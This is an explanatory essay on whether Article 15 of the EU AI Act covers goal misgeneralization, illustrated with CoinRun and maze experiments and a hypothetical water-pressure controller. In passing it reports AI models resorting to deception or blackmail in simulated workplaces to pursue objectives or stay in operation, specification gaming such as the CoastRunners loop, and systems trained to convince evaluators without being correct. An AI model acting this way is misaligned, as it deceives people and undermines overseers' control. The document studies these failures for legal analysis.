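# Does Article 15 of the EU AI Act cover a system that competently pursues the wrong goal?

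## What does Article 15 require, and of whom?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies directly, and member states do not have to turn it into national law first. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, those whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Robustness includes resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies".

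That wording suits familiar failures such as a broken sensor, a corrupted file or a program crash. A system that has learned from data can go wrong in another way. Suppose a company trains a program to rank job applicants by how well they would do the work, but the program learns to look for some trait that the good applicants in its training data happened to share. It ranks quickly and consistently, and no part of it has broken, but it is working towards something the company never intended. The company may discover this only when the program ranks applicants in whom the trait and the ability no longer go together. No court has yet decided whether Article 15 covers such a case, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that scholars have given the surrounding provisions little attention.

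### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* distinguishes four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk uses that are tightly regulated, limited-risk uses that are subject to transparency duties, and minimal-risk uses that are mostly unregulated. Article 15 applies only to the high-risk tier. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules, although a company can build a high-risk system on top of one.

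Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that helps to steer a medical device is a typical candidate. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The new definition, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares with the old one, ties a "safety function" to the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency is therefore not a safety component, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health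 and safety.

The Act's requirements apply in full to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, such as aircraft and motor vehicles, and Article 15 is not one of them. Lawmakers are to write corresponding requirements into the separate laws on those products. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the requirements for an industrial robot with a learned control system will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028.

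The second route is through a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, migration and border control, law enforcement, and the courts and elections. The program that ranks job applicants falls under employment. Article 6(3) lets a provider avoid the classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but the provider must document that assessment before it sells the system and show it to the authorities on request.

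### Why the provider carries the duty

Article 15 states its main duties in terms of what high-risk AI systems "shall be". A system cannot owe a legal duty, and Article 16 requires the provider to ensure that its high-risk systems meet the requirements. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it.

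The duty falls on the provider because Article 15 governs how a system is designed and developed, and the hospital or employer that uses a finished system (the "deployer", in the Act's vocabulary) usually cannot redesign it. The provider also decides the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider has in mind, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

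Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then help the new provider, and since the Omnibus this help expressly includes information about the system's known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

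### Requirements, recitals and standards

Article 15 is the last of a group of requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Recital 66* lists the others: risk management, the quality of data sets, technical documentation and record-keeping, information for deployers, and human oversight. In EU product law, such provisions are known as essential requirements. They are binding, but they specify only the result a product must achieve and leave the technical means open. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure.

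Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in the preamble where the lawmakers give their reasons. They are not legally binding. The EU's Court of Justice uses them to resolve doubts about what an article means, but does not let them override the article's words. This matters for Article 15 because its recitals are in places broader than its text.

A harmonised standard fills in the technical detail. European standardisation bodies write it at the Commission's request, and once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers, as the introductory note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it must show with its own evidence that it has met the requirements. The standards for the AI Act are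 late, which the lawmakers gave as one reason for postponing the requirements. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not amend Article 15, so the text adopted in 2024 is still in force. The amendments follow the order of the Act and go from Article 11 straight to Article 17.

The requirements for high-risk systems were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. As of October 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind any provider, which is enough to explain why no court has ruled on it.

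Some systems will remain exempt even after those dates. A provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A ranking program first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt indefinitely. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

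The Commission may also limit how far Article 15 applies to products covered by Section A of Annex I. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where a product law already gives protection equal to or higher than that of Articles 9 to 15. It can limit the application of those articles in these cases, but must not reduce the overall level of protection.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The authentic text of Article 15 is in the Official Journal of 12 July 2024, and EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, gives the reference. Paraphrases can change its meaning. For example, the European Commission's *Article 15* page has a short summary above the numbered paragraphs, with a warning that it has no legal force. The summary changes "shall be as resilient as possible" to "should be resilient", which weakens the obligation and leaves out how resilient the system has to be.

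Under the general duty in paragraph 1, a provider must design and develop a high-risk system so that it achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and performs consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a tool for reading X-rays and a tool for sorting asylum files need not meet the same figure. The Act does not define any of the three qualities, and the sixty-eight definitions in Article 3 as adopted do not include "error" or "fault" either. The closest defined term is "performance", which means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

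Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance. Recital 74 cites the EU's existing law on measuring instruments as a model. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a weighing scale measures one quantity and can be checked against a reference weight, while experts still disagree about what the equivalent would be for many AI systems. Paragraph 2 places no duty on providers, but paragraph 1 binds them whether or not good benchmarks exist.

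Under paragraph 3, the provider must state the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. For the ranking program, the metric might be the share of applicants it places in the same group as a panel of experienced recruiters would. Paragraph 3 covers only accuracy, while Article 13, which governs the instructions in more detail, covers information on robustness.

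Paragraph 4 deals with robustness and has three parts. Its first sentence requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and most of the argument about wrong goals depends on this requirement. These problems may arise inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly from contact with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures against them, so procedures and staffing count as well as code.

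Robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, meaning spare capacity or a second mechanism that takes over when the first one fails, and this can include backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" leaves the provider free to use other means. The part of Recital 75 that the consultancy DATUREX reproduces gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when certain anomalies appear or when it operates outside preset boundaries. The opening of the recital, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes the danger more broadly than paragraph 4 does, as "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour", and adds "unexpected situations" to the errors, faults and inconsistencies.

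The last part of paragraph 4 covers systems that continue to learn after sale. The outputs of such a system can influence its later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. For example, if an employer hires the applicants a program recommends, and the program then learns from the records of those hires, a bias in its early recommendations can reinforce itself. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of possibly biased outputs influencing later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loop that remains. This part does not cover a system that stops learning when its training ends.

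Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. The AI-specific attacks it names include tampering with training data or with ready-made components used in training, crafting inputs that lead the model into a mistake, and extracting confidential information. The list ends with "model flaws", which are not a kind of attack. The term probably doesn't cover a wrong goal, because it appears in a paragraph on cybersecurity and more naturally means a flaw that an outsider could exploit. A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but not those on accuracy or robustness. That rule comes from the Cyber Resilience Act itself, and the Omnibus only repeats it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

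The rule on attacks does not cover the program that ranks job applicants, because nobody has attacked it. The rule on feedback loops does not cover it either if the program no longer learns after training. That leaves the general duty in paragraph 1 and the reference to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in paragraph 4, neither of which mentions a system's goal. The word "objectives" appears in the Act's definition of an AI system but not in Article 15. The question is whether competently pursuing a goal the provider never intended can count as a lack of accuracy or robustness under paragraph 1, or as an error, fault or inconsistency under paragraph 4.

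## What is competent pursuit of a wrong goal?

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. A system gets correct feedback throughout training and performs well there, but under new conditions it keeps its skills and uses them to pursue a goal its developer didn't intend. The wrong goal usually becomes apparent only after this change in conditions, called a "distribution shift", because in training it led to the same behaviour as the right goal.

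The system has learned a proxy, something that accompanies the intended goal in training but can diverge from it later. In the hiring example, the proxy is the trait that the good applicants happened to share. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions for the problem to arise. Training must be varied enough for the system to acquire real skill instead of memorising a routine, and there must be a proxy that later diverges from the intended goal. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions. Meeting them does not guarantee that the system learns a wrong goal, because much also depends on which patterns its design and training method favour. But a proxy is often easier to learn than the intended goal, since it may involve simpler features or bring reward more often.

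### The coin and the maze

Langosco and colleagues also ran the first experiments on the problem. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error as training strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. It trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

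The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went wrong far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and similarly found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. A small change was enough, but someone had to know to vary the coin's position, because the many other differences among the 100,000 levels didn't help.

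Langosco and colleagues then trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It relied on location even when the cheese's position had varied slightly during training, so a proxy can replace the intended goal without matching it perfectly.

Another maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs in which it could reach the gem only through the line). Training had given it no reason to prefer lines to yellow things, and going for the gem is a mistake only if the maker wanted lines. We therefore need to know what the maker intended before we can call a goal wrong,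 and we can't learn that from the system's behaviour alone.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of what a system does. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning the record of the system's situations and actions in one run. One explanation treats the system as an "agent" that pursues some reward function $R$. Since nobody knows which one, every candidate gets a weight $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ for how plausible it is in advance, and the probability of the trajectory is a weighted sum:

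$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

The other explanation treats the system as a "device" that follows some rule $d$ for turning observations into actions, without optimising anything:

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the new conditions and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its runs. This means the system does badly by its maker's standard, but a goal explains its behaviour better than an unoptimised rule does. For example, if it reaches the same corner of a maze from every starting point, a single goal explains all its routes more simply than a rule that has to account for each turn.

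The researchers tried the calculation on routes across a 20 by 20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the routes that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 for routes that wandered at random until they hit a memorised path. But the researchers had constructed these routes to be clear cases. They did not do the calculation for CoinRun or the mazes, and instead named a plausible proxy that fitted what the agent did. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large, complex environments, so an auditor could hardly run it on an industrial product.

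Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. A system is "capable" of a task if a little tuning, such as a short round of extra training, would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is "consistent with" a goal if what it does without any tuning can be viewed as performing the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new conditions, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one. They call their account of capability provisional, and "a little tuning" is vague.

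The two definitions can classify the same agent differently. Suppose the CoinRun agent could not detect a coin away from the end of the level, and could not learn to with a short retraining. It would still earn little reward and run purposefully to the right, which is enough to meet the definition by Langosco and colleagues. Under the definition by Shah and colleagues, this would be a capability failure, because the agent was not capable of fetching the coin.

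Neither definition requires the system to contain a representation of its goal. Shah and colleagues say this explicitly, and add that the system need not have a "desire" to pursue the goal. Langosco and colleagues say the problem can occur in a system that has not learned any internal optimisation process. Both definitions describe what a system does, so people can use them without taking a view about machine minds.

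### How it differs from a breakdown

In a capability failure, the system no longer acts competently towards any goal. Shah and colleagues demonstrate the difference with an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed between episodes. The agent received a reward for visiting the right sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one, and its input included its past rewards. In training, an "expert" bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

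Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent still followed it, skillfully steering around obstacles while collecting one penalty after another. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a capability failure, and it did much less harm to the score. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, whereas following the anti-expert led to a heavily negative score.

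The difference also affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a program that plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions and then scoring them. Better predictions will probably make it less likely to blunder, but if its scoring is skewed, they may only make it more efficient at reaching the wrong outcome. A provider that responds to every bad result by improving the system's general competence could therefore make a wrong goal more harmful.

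### How it differs from a badly chosen reward

A system can also pursue a wrong goal because its maker asked for the wrong thing. This is called specification gaming. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the standard example, an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could circle endlessly, crash repeatedly, catch fire and still earn more points than it would by finishing the race.

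The CoastRunners agent scored very well on a flawed reward, whereas the CoinRun agent had a sound reward and scored badly on it once the coin had moved. Shah and colleagues explain the difference using three objectives: the one the designers intend, the one they build into the training, and the one the system's behaviour amounts to. In specification gaming, the designers build in a different objective from the one they intend. In goal misgeneralization, they build in the right objective, but the training examples are compatible with several goals and the system settles on one they didn't intend.

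Specification gaming has already affected real people. Hadshar cites a healthcare screening system whose makers trained it to predict the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less was spent on Black patients' care because they had unequal access to it, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

Whether the hiring program shows goal misgeneralization depends on the records the company trained it on. If the records correctly showed who did the work well, and the program learned the shared trait only because good workers tended to have it, that is goal misgeneralization. If the records contained ratings from managers who favoured people with the trait, that is not goal misgeneralization, because the program learned exactly what the ratings rewarded. A rejected applicant could not tell the difference, and neither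 could an inspector who watched the program at work without knowing how the company had trained it.

### Does the behaviour show a goal at all?

Hadshar mainly objects that researchers can observe only what these systems do, so the experiments cannot establish which goal a system has learned, or whether it has learned one. She quotes an interview in which Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of Shah's paper, concedes that "goal misgeneralization" is partly shorthand and that a system may just be following the wrong rule of thumb.

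A further CoinRun test shows that it can be hard to say which goal an agent as a whole has learned. The agent's behaviour fitted both "run right" and "run to the end wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "run right". But the part of the program that had learned to estimate future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The part that chose the agent's actions and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different proxies.

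Hadshar also doubts that goal and capability can be separated so clearly outside games. One program for classifying photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Shah and colleagues interpret this as competent pursuit of the wrong goal, detecting rulers. Hadshar considers it just as much a failure of capability, since a program that detects rulers cannot reliably detect cancer. Langosco and colleagues also find the two hard to separate in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, and say that this is one reason they studied games. The difficulty matters for the AI Act because many of the systems it treats as high-risk are likely to be programs that classify or score things, like the one that ranks job applicants.

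These objections count against any claim about what happens inside the system, but much less against the two definitions, which refer only to behaviour. Hadshar allows that a sufficiently capable system that acts as though it had the wrong goal may be misaligned for practical purposes, whatever it represents internally. Ngo and colleagues treat the claim about internal goals as separate and stronger. They say a system has internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, and they considered it an open question how far existing systems do this.

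Describing a system as having a goal is also useful when it helps predict what the system will do next. Someone who knew that the CoinRun agent "runs right" could have predicted what would happen when the coin moved, which was not possible from its good training performance alone. Such predictions are most of what a provider needs from the word "goal" when it has to anticipate failures.

It is much less clear how often the problem occurs in practice. Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to display it. The agent that followed the anti-expert is one of the exceptions, since its makers had trained it for other research. In 2023 Hadshar found examples in demonstrations but none in deployed systems, and no evidence of real-world harm.

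### Language models and agents

Language models can show the same pattern. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the missing values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The model did well with one unknown or three. When there were none, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer. Every sample had included a question before the answer, so none showed that asking was sometimes unnecessary.

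Their other example is less certain. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had tuned with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from questions that were nearly all innocent, then answered a harmful one the same way. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

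The newer evidence concerns language models that act as agents, using tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) surveys much of it. In simulated workplaces, models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 often resorted to deception or blackmail when it seemed useful for reaching an objective or staying in operation, in some cases while acknowledging that it broke the rules. The models were plainly competent, and their makers did not intend this behaviour. It is harder to call it goal misgeneralization, because the survey does not establish that the training feedback was correct or that some other goal had fitted it equally well.

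Pierucci and colleagues also report studies in which larger models made more coherent choices between outcomes, and researchers could infer the strength of these preferences from the models' internal activity using simple statistical tools. Hadshar complained that researchers could see only behaviour, but these findings suggest that some models do represent something like values. However, coherent preferences are not necessarily wrong, and a model can have them without acting on them. Pierucci and colleagues still name the experiments on goal misgeneralization, most of them in games, as the most direct evidence of spontaneously acquired goals. The newer work makes it more plausible that widely used systems could be affected, but it includes no case as clear as CoinRun.

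### A water-pressure controller

None of these examples is a high-risk system under the AI Act, so a hypothetical one is useful. Suppose a company builds a safety controller for a city's water network. A separate, conventional system runs the pumps and delivers the water. The controller is an extra layer of protection. It reads the pressure in each of the city's ten districts and adjusts valves when the pressure could burst a main or fall so low that dirty water seeps into the pipes.

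The company trains the controller in a simulation and correctly rewards it for keeping the pressure in all ten districts within a safe range. In the simulated network, the pressure in every district rises and falls with the reading on one central gauge. The controller learns to hold that gauge steady. It passes its tests, and the company sells it to the city's water utility, after which it stops learning.

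Later the utility extends the network so that two of the districts get their water through a new main, and their pressure no longer follows the central gauge. The controller still receives readings from both districts and can adjust their valves. It keeps the central gauge steady, quickly and precisely, while the pressure in the two districts drifts out of the safe band. Its sensors, valves and software all work, and nobody has tampered with it.

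The controller meets the definition by Langosco and colleagues if it now scores badly on the original reward and the goal of a steady gauge explains its valve movements better than an unoptimised rule would. It meets the definition by Shah and colleagues if, in addition, a short round of training on the extended network would teach it to protect all ten districts. If the two districts had no sensors and valves, the controller could not do the task, and this would be a capability failure. If the company had rewarded only a steady gauge, this would be specification gaming, although the controller might behave in exactly the same way. An engineer might prefer to say that the controller regulates the wrong variable, and neither definition requires it to have a goal in any stronger sense.

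The AI Act would probably treat this controller as high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function", and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The controller therefore has to be separate from the pump control, which would fit the recital poorly because the city could not deliver water without it.

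The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, lists an AI pressure sensor for monitoring drinking water as a high-risk system. It does not mention a controller. No authority has confirmed that a controller would also be high-risk, but the inference is reasonable, because a controller acts on the pressure and so protects the pipes at least as directly as a sensor that measures it. The same page also lists as high-risk a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights.

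The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), add two conditions. The user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so we assume that the water utility is one. The system must also have a direct protective function, such as preventing, controlling or limiting harm.

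Whether software has a safety function depends on its purpose, so the same software would probably not be high-risk under point 2 if the company sold it to save electricity. In this example, the company's documents describe the purpose as protecting the mains and the public in every district, with no exception for later extensions. The company also first sells this model after the postponed duties take effect in December 2027, so it must ensure that the controller complies with Article 15.

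## Does the Act separate a system's objective from its intended purpose?

Machine-learning researchers call the water controller's goal wrong because its designers wanted something else. The AI Act applies a different standard, set out in three of the definitions in Article 3.

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The Act does not define "objectives", but in this definition they are the system's own. Under Article 3(12), the provider specifies the intended purpose, which covers both the use and the "specific context and conditions of use". Article 3(18) defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". A system can therefore fully achieve its own objectives and still perform badly in the Act's sense.

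Recital 12 states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a given context. It gives no example and does not tell providers what to do when the two differ.

### How the Commission explains the difference

The fullest official explanation is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, drafted in February 2025 and finalized that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

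The Commission describes explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, for example as a cumulative reward for the system to maximise. It describes implicit objectives as goals that nobody has stated but that people can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. These may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

The controller's learned goal fits this description of an implicit objective well. Nobody stated it, it arose from the simulation, and an engineer could deduce it from the valve movements. The Commission's test is based on behaviour, as are the two research definitions, so an authority could apply it without deciding whether the controller represents a goal internally.

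But the Commission seems to have meant a milder difference when it explained Recital 12. It describes objectives as internal to the system and the intended purpose as "externally oriented", and gives the example of a company's virtual assistant. The assistant's objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose may be to help a particular department with certain tasks, which also requires suitable documents, questions within the assistant's domain and a sensible place in the department's workflow. Meeting the objective helps to serve the purpose. The assistant might answer well and still be of little use to the department, but better answers would never make things worse. The controller's objective, by contrast, can conflict with its purpose, because the controller may set the valves in the two newly connected districts to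 suit the gauge when the people living there need a different setting.

The Commission's guidelines do not discuss a conflict between a system's objective and its intended purpose. The Commission wrote them to help people decide whether software counts as an AI system, and the answer does not depend on which objective the software has. The Act does not expressly require a provider to make a system's objectives match its intended purpose, to look for a difference or to report one.

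Recital 12 would give a provider only a weak defence. The provider might argue that the lawmakers knew objectives and purposes could differ and treated this as normal. But almost every system has an objective narrower than its purpose, as the virtual assistant does, and accepting this does not mean accepting an objective that works against the purpose.

### The provider's documents as the standard

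The Act's standard is therefore the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that it matters both for deciding whether a system is high-risk and for assessing whether it meets the requirements. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the concept is common to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for product safety laws. Intended purpose suits a lift or a toy, which has no objectives of its own that could differ from the manufacturer's purpose.

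Article 3(12) ties a system's intended purpose to the provider's own documents, which has an advantage over asking what the designers had in mind. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that nobody can observe intentions directly, and that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After an accident, it is easy to choose whichever of these the system violated. The documents limit that choice because most of them exist before anything goes wrong.

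The disadvantage is that these documents describe a use, which is often compatible with several goals. For example, "ranking applicants for sales jobs" does not specify which qualities should count. If the engineers knew which qualities they wanted but nobody wrote them down, the program could depart from what the engineers wanted without departing from its intended purpose.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and calls the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its foundational flaw, because AI agents generate new, unprogrammed paths to an objective. That seems too strong, since an authority can still ask whether an agent that took an unexpected path achieved what its provider had promised. But it cannot object to the path itself on the basis of the intended purpose unless the provider's documents limit how the agent may work.

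### Does the definition of performance create a duty?

Article 15 does not require a high-risk system to reach a particular level of performance. Paragraph 1 requires consistent performance only in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the article's other mentions of performance concern benchmarks and outside attacks. The definition of performance in Article 3(18) therefore creates no duty by itself.

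The appropriate level of accuracy and robustness depends on the intended purpose, so an authority could still argue that a system which does not achieve its purpose is not accurate or robust enough. Nolte and colleagues provide some support for this argument by tracing Article 15 to the ethics guidelines that a Commission-appointed expert group published in 2019. Those guidelines describe technical robustness as ensuring that AI systems "reliably behave as intended", which comes closer to requiring the right goal than anything in Article 15. But the lawmakers did not put that phrase in the Article, and an earlier, voluntary text can't create a binding duty.

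The indirect route also leaves a gap, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates with a vending machine. The AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run a small vending machine in its office at a profit. Claude found drinks employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked, and it lost money. An improved version later lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. Claude did not achieve its purpose, but it is much harder to say which accuracy figure was too low. The paper concludes that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor proxies for an agent's performance, although robustness comes closest. The machine was not a high-risk system, and its losses may have come from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. A duty to achieve the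 intended purpose would cover such a failure whatever its cause, while duties of accuracy and robustness cover it only if courts interpret those words broadly.

In Article 3(18), "ability" is most naturally read as what the system can do as supplied. Shah and colleagues use a broader meaning, calling a system capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Under that meaning, the controller would legally perform well even while two districts had unsafe water pressure, because a short retraining would fix the problem. The lawmakers cannot have meant that, since the utility has to use the controller it bought. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standardisation bodies, repeats the Act's definition and adds that performance is evaluated in the system's context of use. The draft is not an official interpretation, but it supports the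 narrower reading.

### A correct reward, a flawed reward and a harmful purpose

The controller has a clear purpose but a misgeneralized goal. Once the network has grown, the controller no longer protects every district as the company promised in its documents, so its performance in the Act's sense is inadequate. The company could not easily blame the utility for extending the network, because a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23) is a change to the AI system itself, and the utility changed its pipes rather than the controller.

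The controller is harder to judge before the extension, when it already had the wrong goal but still protected all ten districts. But performance is an ability, and a system can lack an ability before anyone needs it. A lifeboat that would sink in high waves lacks the ability to rescue people at sea, even while it is floating in a calm harbour. If the intended purpose includes extended networks, the controller arguably could not fulfil that purpose on the day the company sold it, and the provider has to meet Article 15 before the sale. The definition of performance can therefore cover a wrong goal that has not yet caused trouble, but only if the intended purpose includes the conditions in which the trouble would appear.

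If the company had rewarded the controller only for a steady gauge, the problem would be what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, also known as specification gaming. In one experiment the report describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

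This controller can be defective even though it does exactly what the reward specifies, because the reward is an explicit objective and Article 3(18) measures performance against the intended purpose. It leaves the same two districts unprotected as the controller with the correct reward did, so its performance is equally poor. The distinction between a flawed reward and a misgeneralized goal matters to researchers but makes no difference under this definition. In practice, the company with the flawed reward is in a worse position, since it could have found the problem by comparing the reward with its brochure.

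The technical documentation might state that the controller holds the central gauge steady, while the brochure promises protection for every district. Article 3(12) lists both documents without ranking them. In its 2026 draft guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to describe any limits on use clearly and coherently across all their materials. It wrote this about classification, but the same reasoning suggests that a provider could not rely on a technical annex to withdraw a promise made in its brochure.

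Under the definition, a system can count as performing well because it achieves a harmful purpose. For example, a company might sell a program that finds the applicants least likely to take parental leave, state this purpose in its documents, and train the program to rank applicants accurately. The program's objective would match its intended purpose, and its performance would be excellent. If the program had misgeneralized and ranked people by typing speed instead, its performance would have been poor, even though the applicants would have been better off.

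Article 15 therefore gives no ground for objecting to the purpose. An employer that used this program would probably break sex discrimination law, and other parts of the AI Act deal with risks to fundamental rights. The Commission also stresses in the draft guidelines that a use is not lawful merely because it is listed as an example of a high-risk system. A wrong goal is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to do serious harm.

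### What if the purpose is vague?

All of this assumes that the documents state a definite purpose. Suppose a provider sells a system to "assist with triage" in hospital emergency departments, a use that Annex III treats as high-risk. The system could rank patients by their risk of dying within a day, by how much harm a delay would do them, or by how quickly staff could treat and discharge them. Suppose also that the developers wanted it to rank by risk of dying and gave it correct feedback, but it learned to favour patients whom staff could discharge quickly. Researchers would call this goal misgeneralization, but the provider could answer that the system still serves its stated purpose because it assists with triage.

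On a literal reading, the provider has a point. Performance is a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the provider, who writes that purpose, can make it easier to achieve by demanding less.

The Commission's draft guidelines count against this reading. They require providers to describe a system's functionalities and envisaged use, "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use". If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

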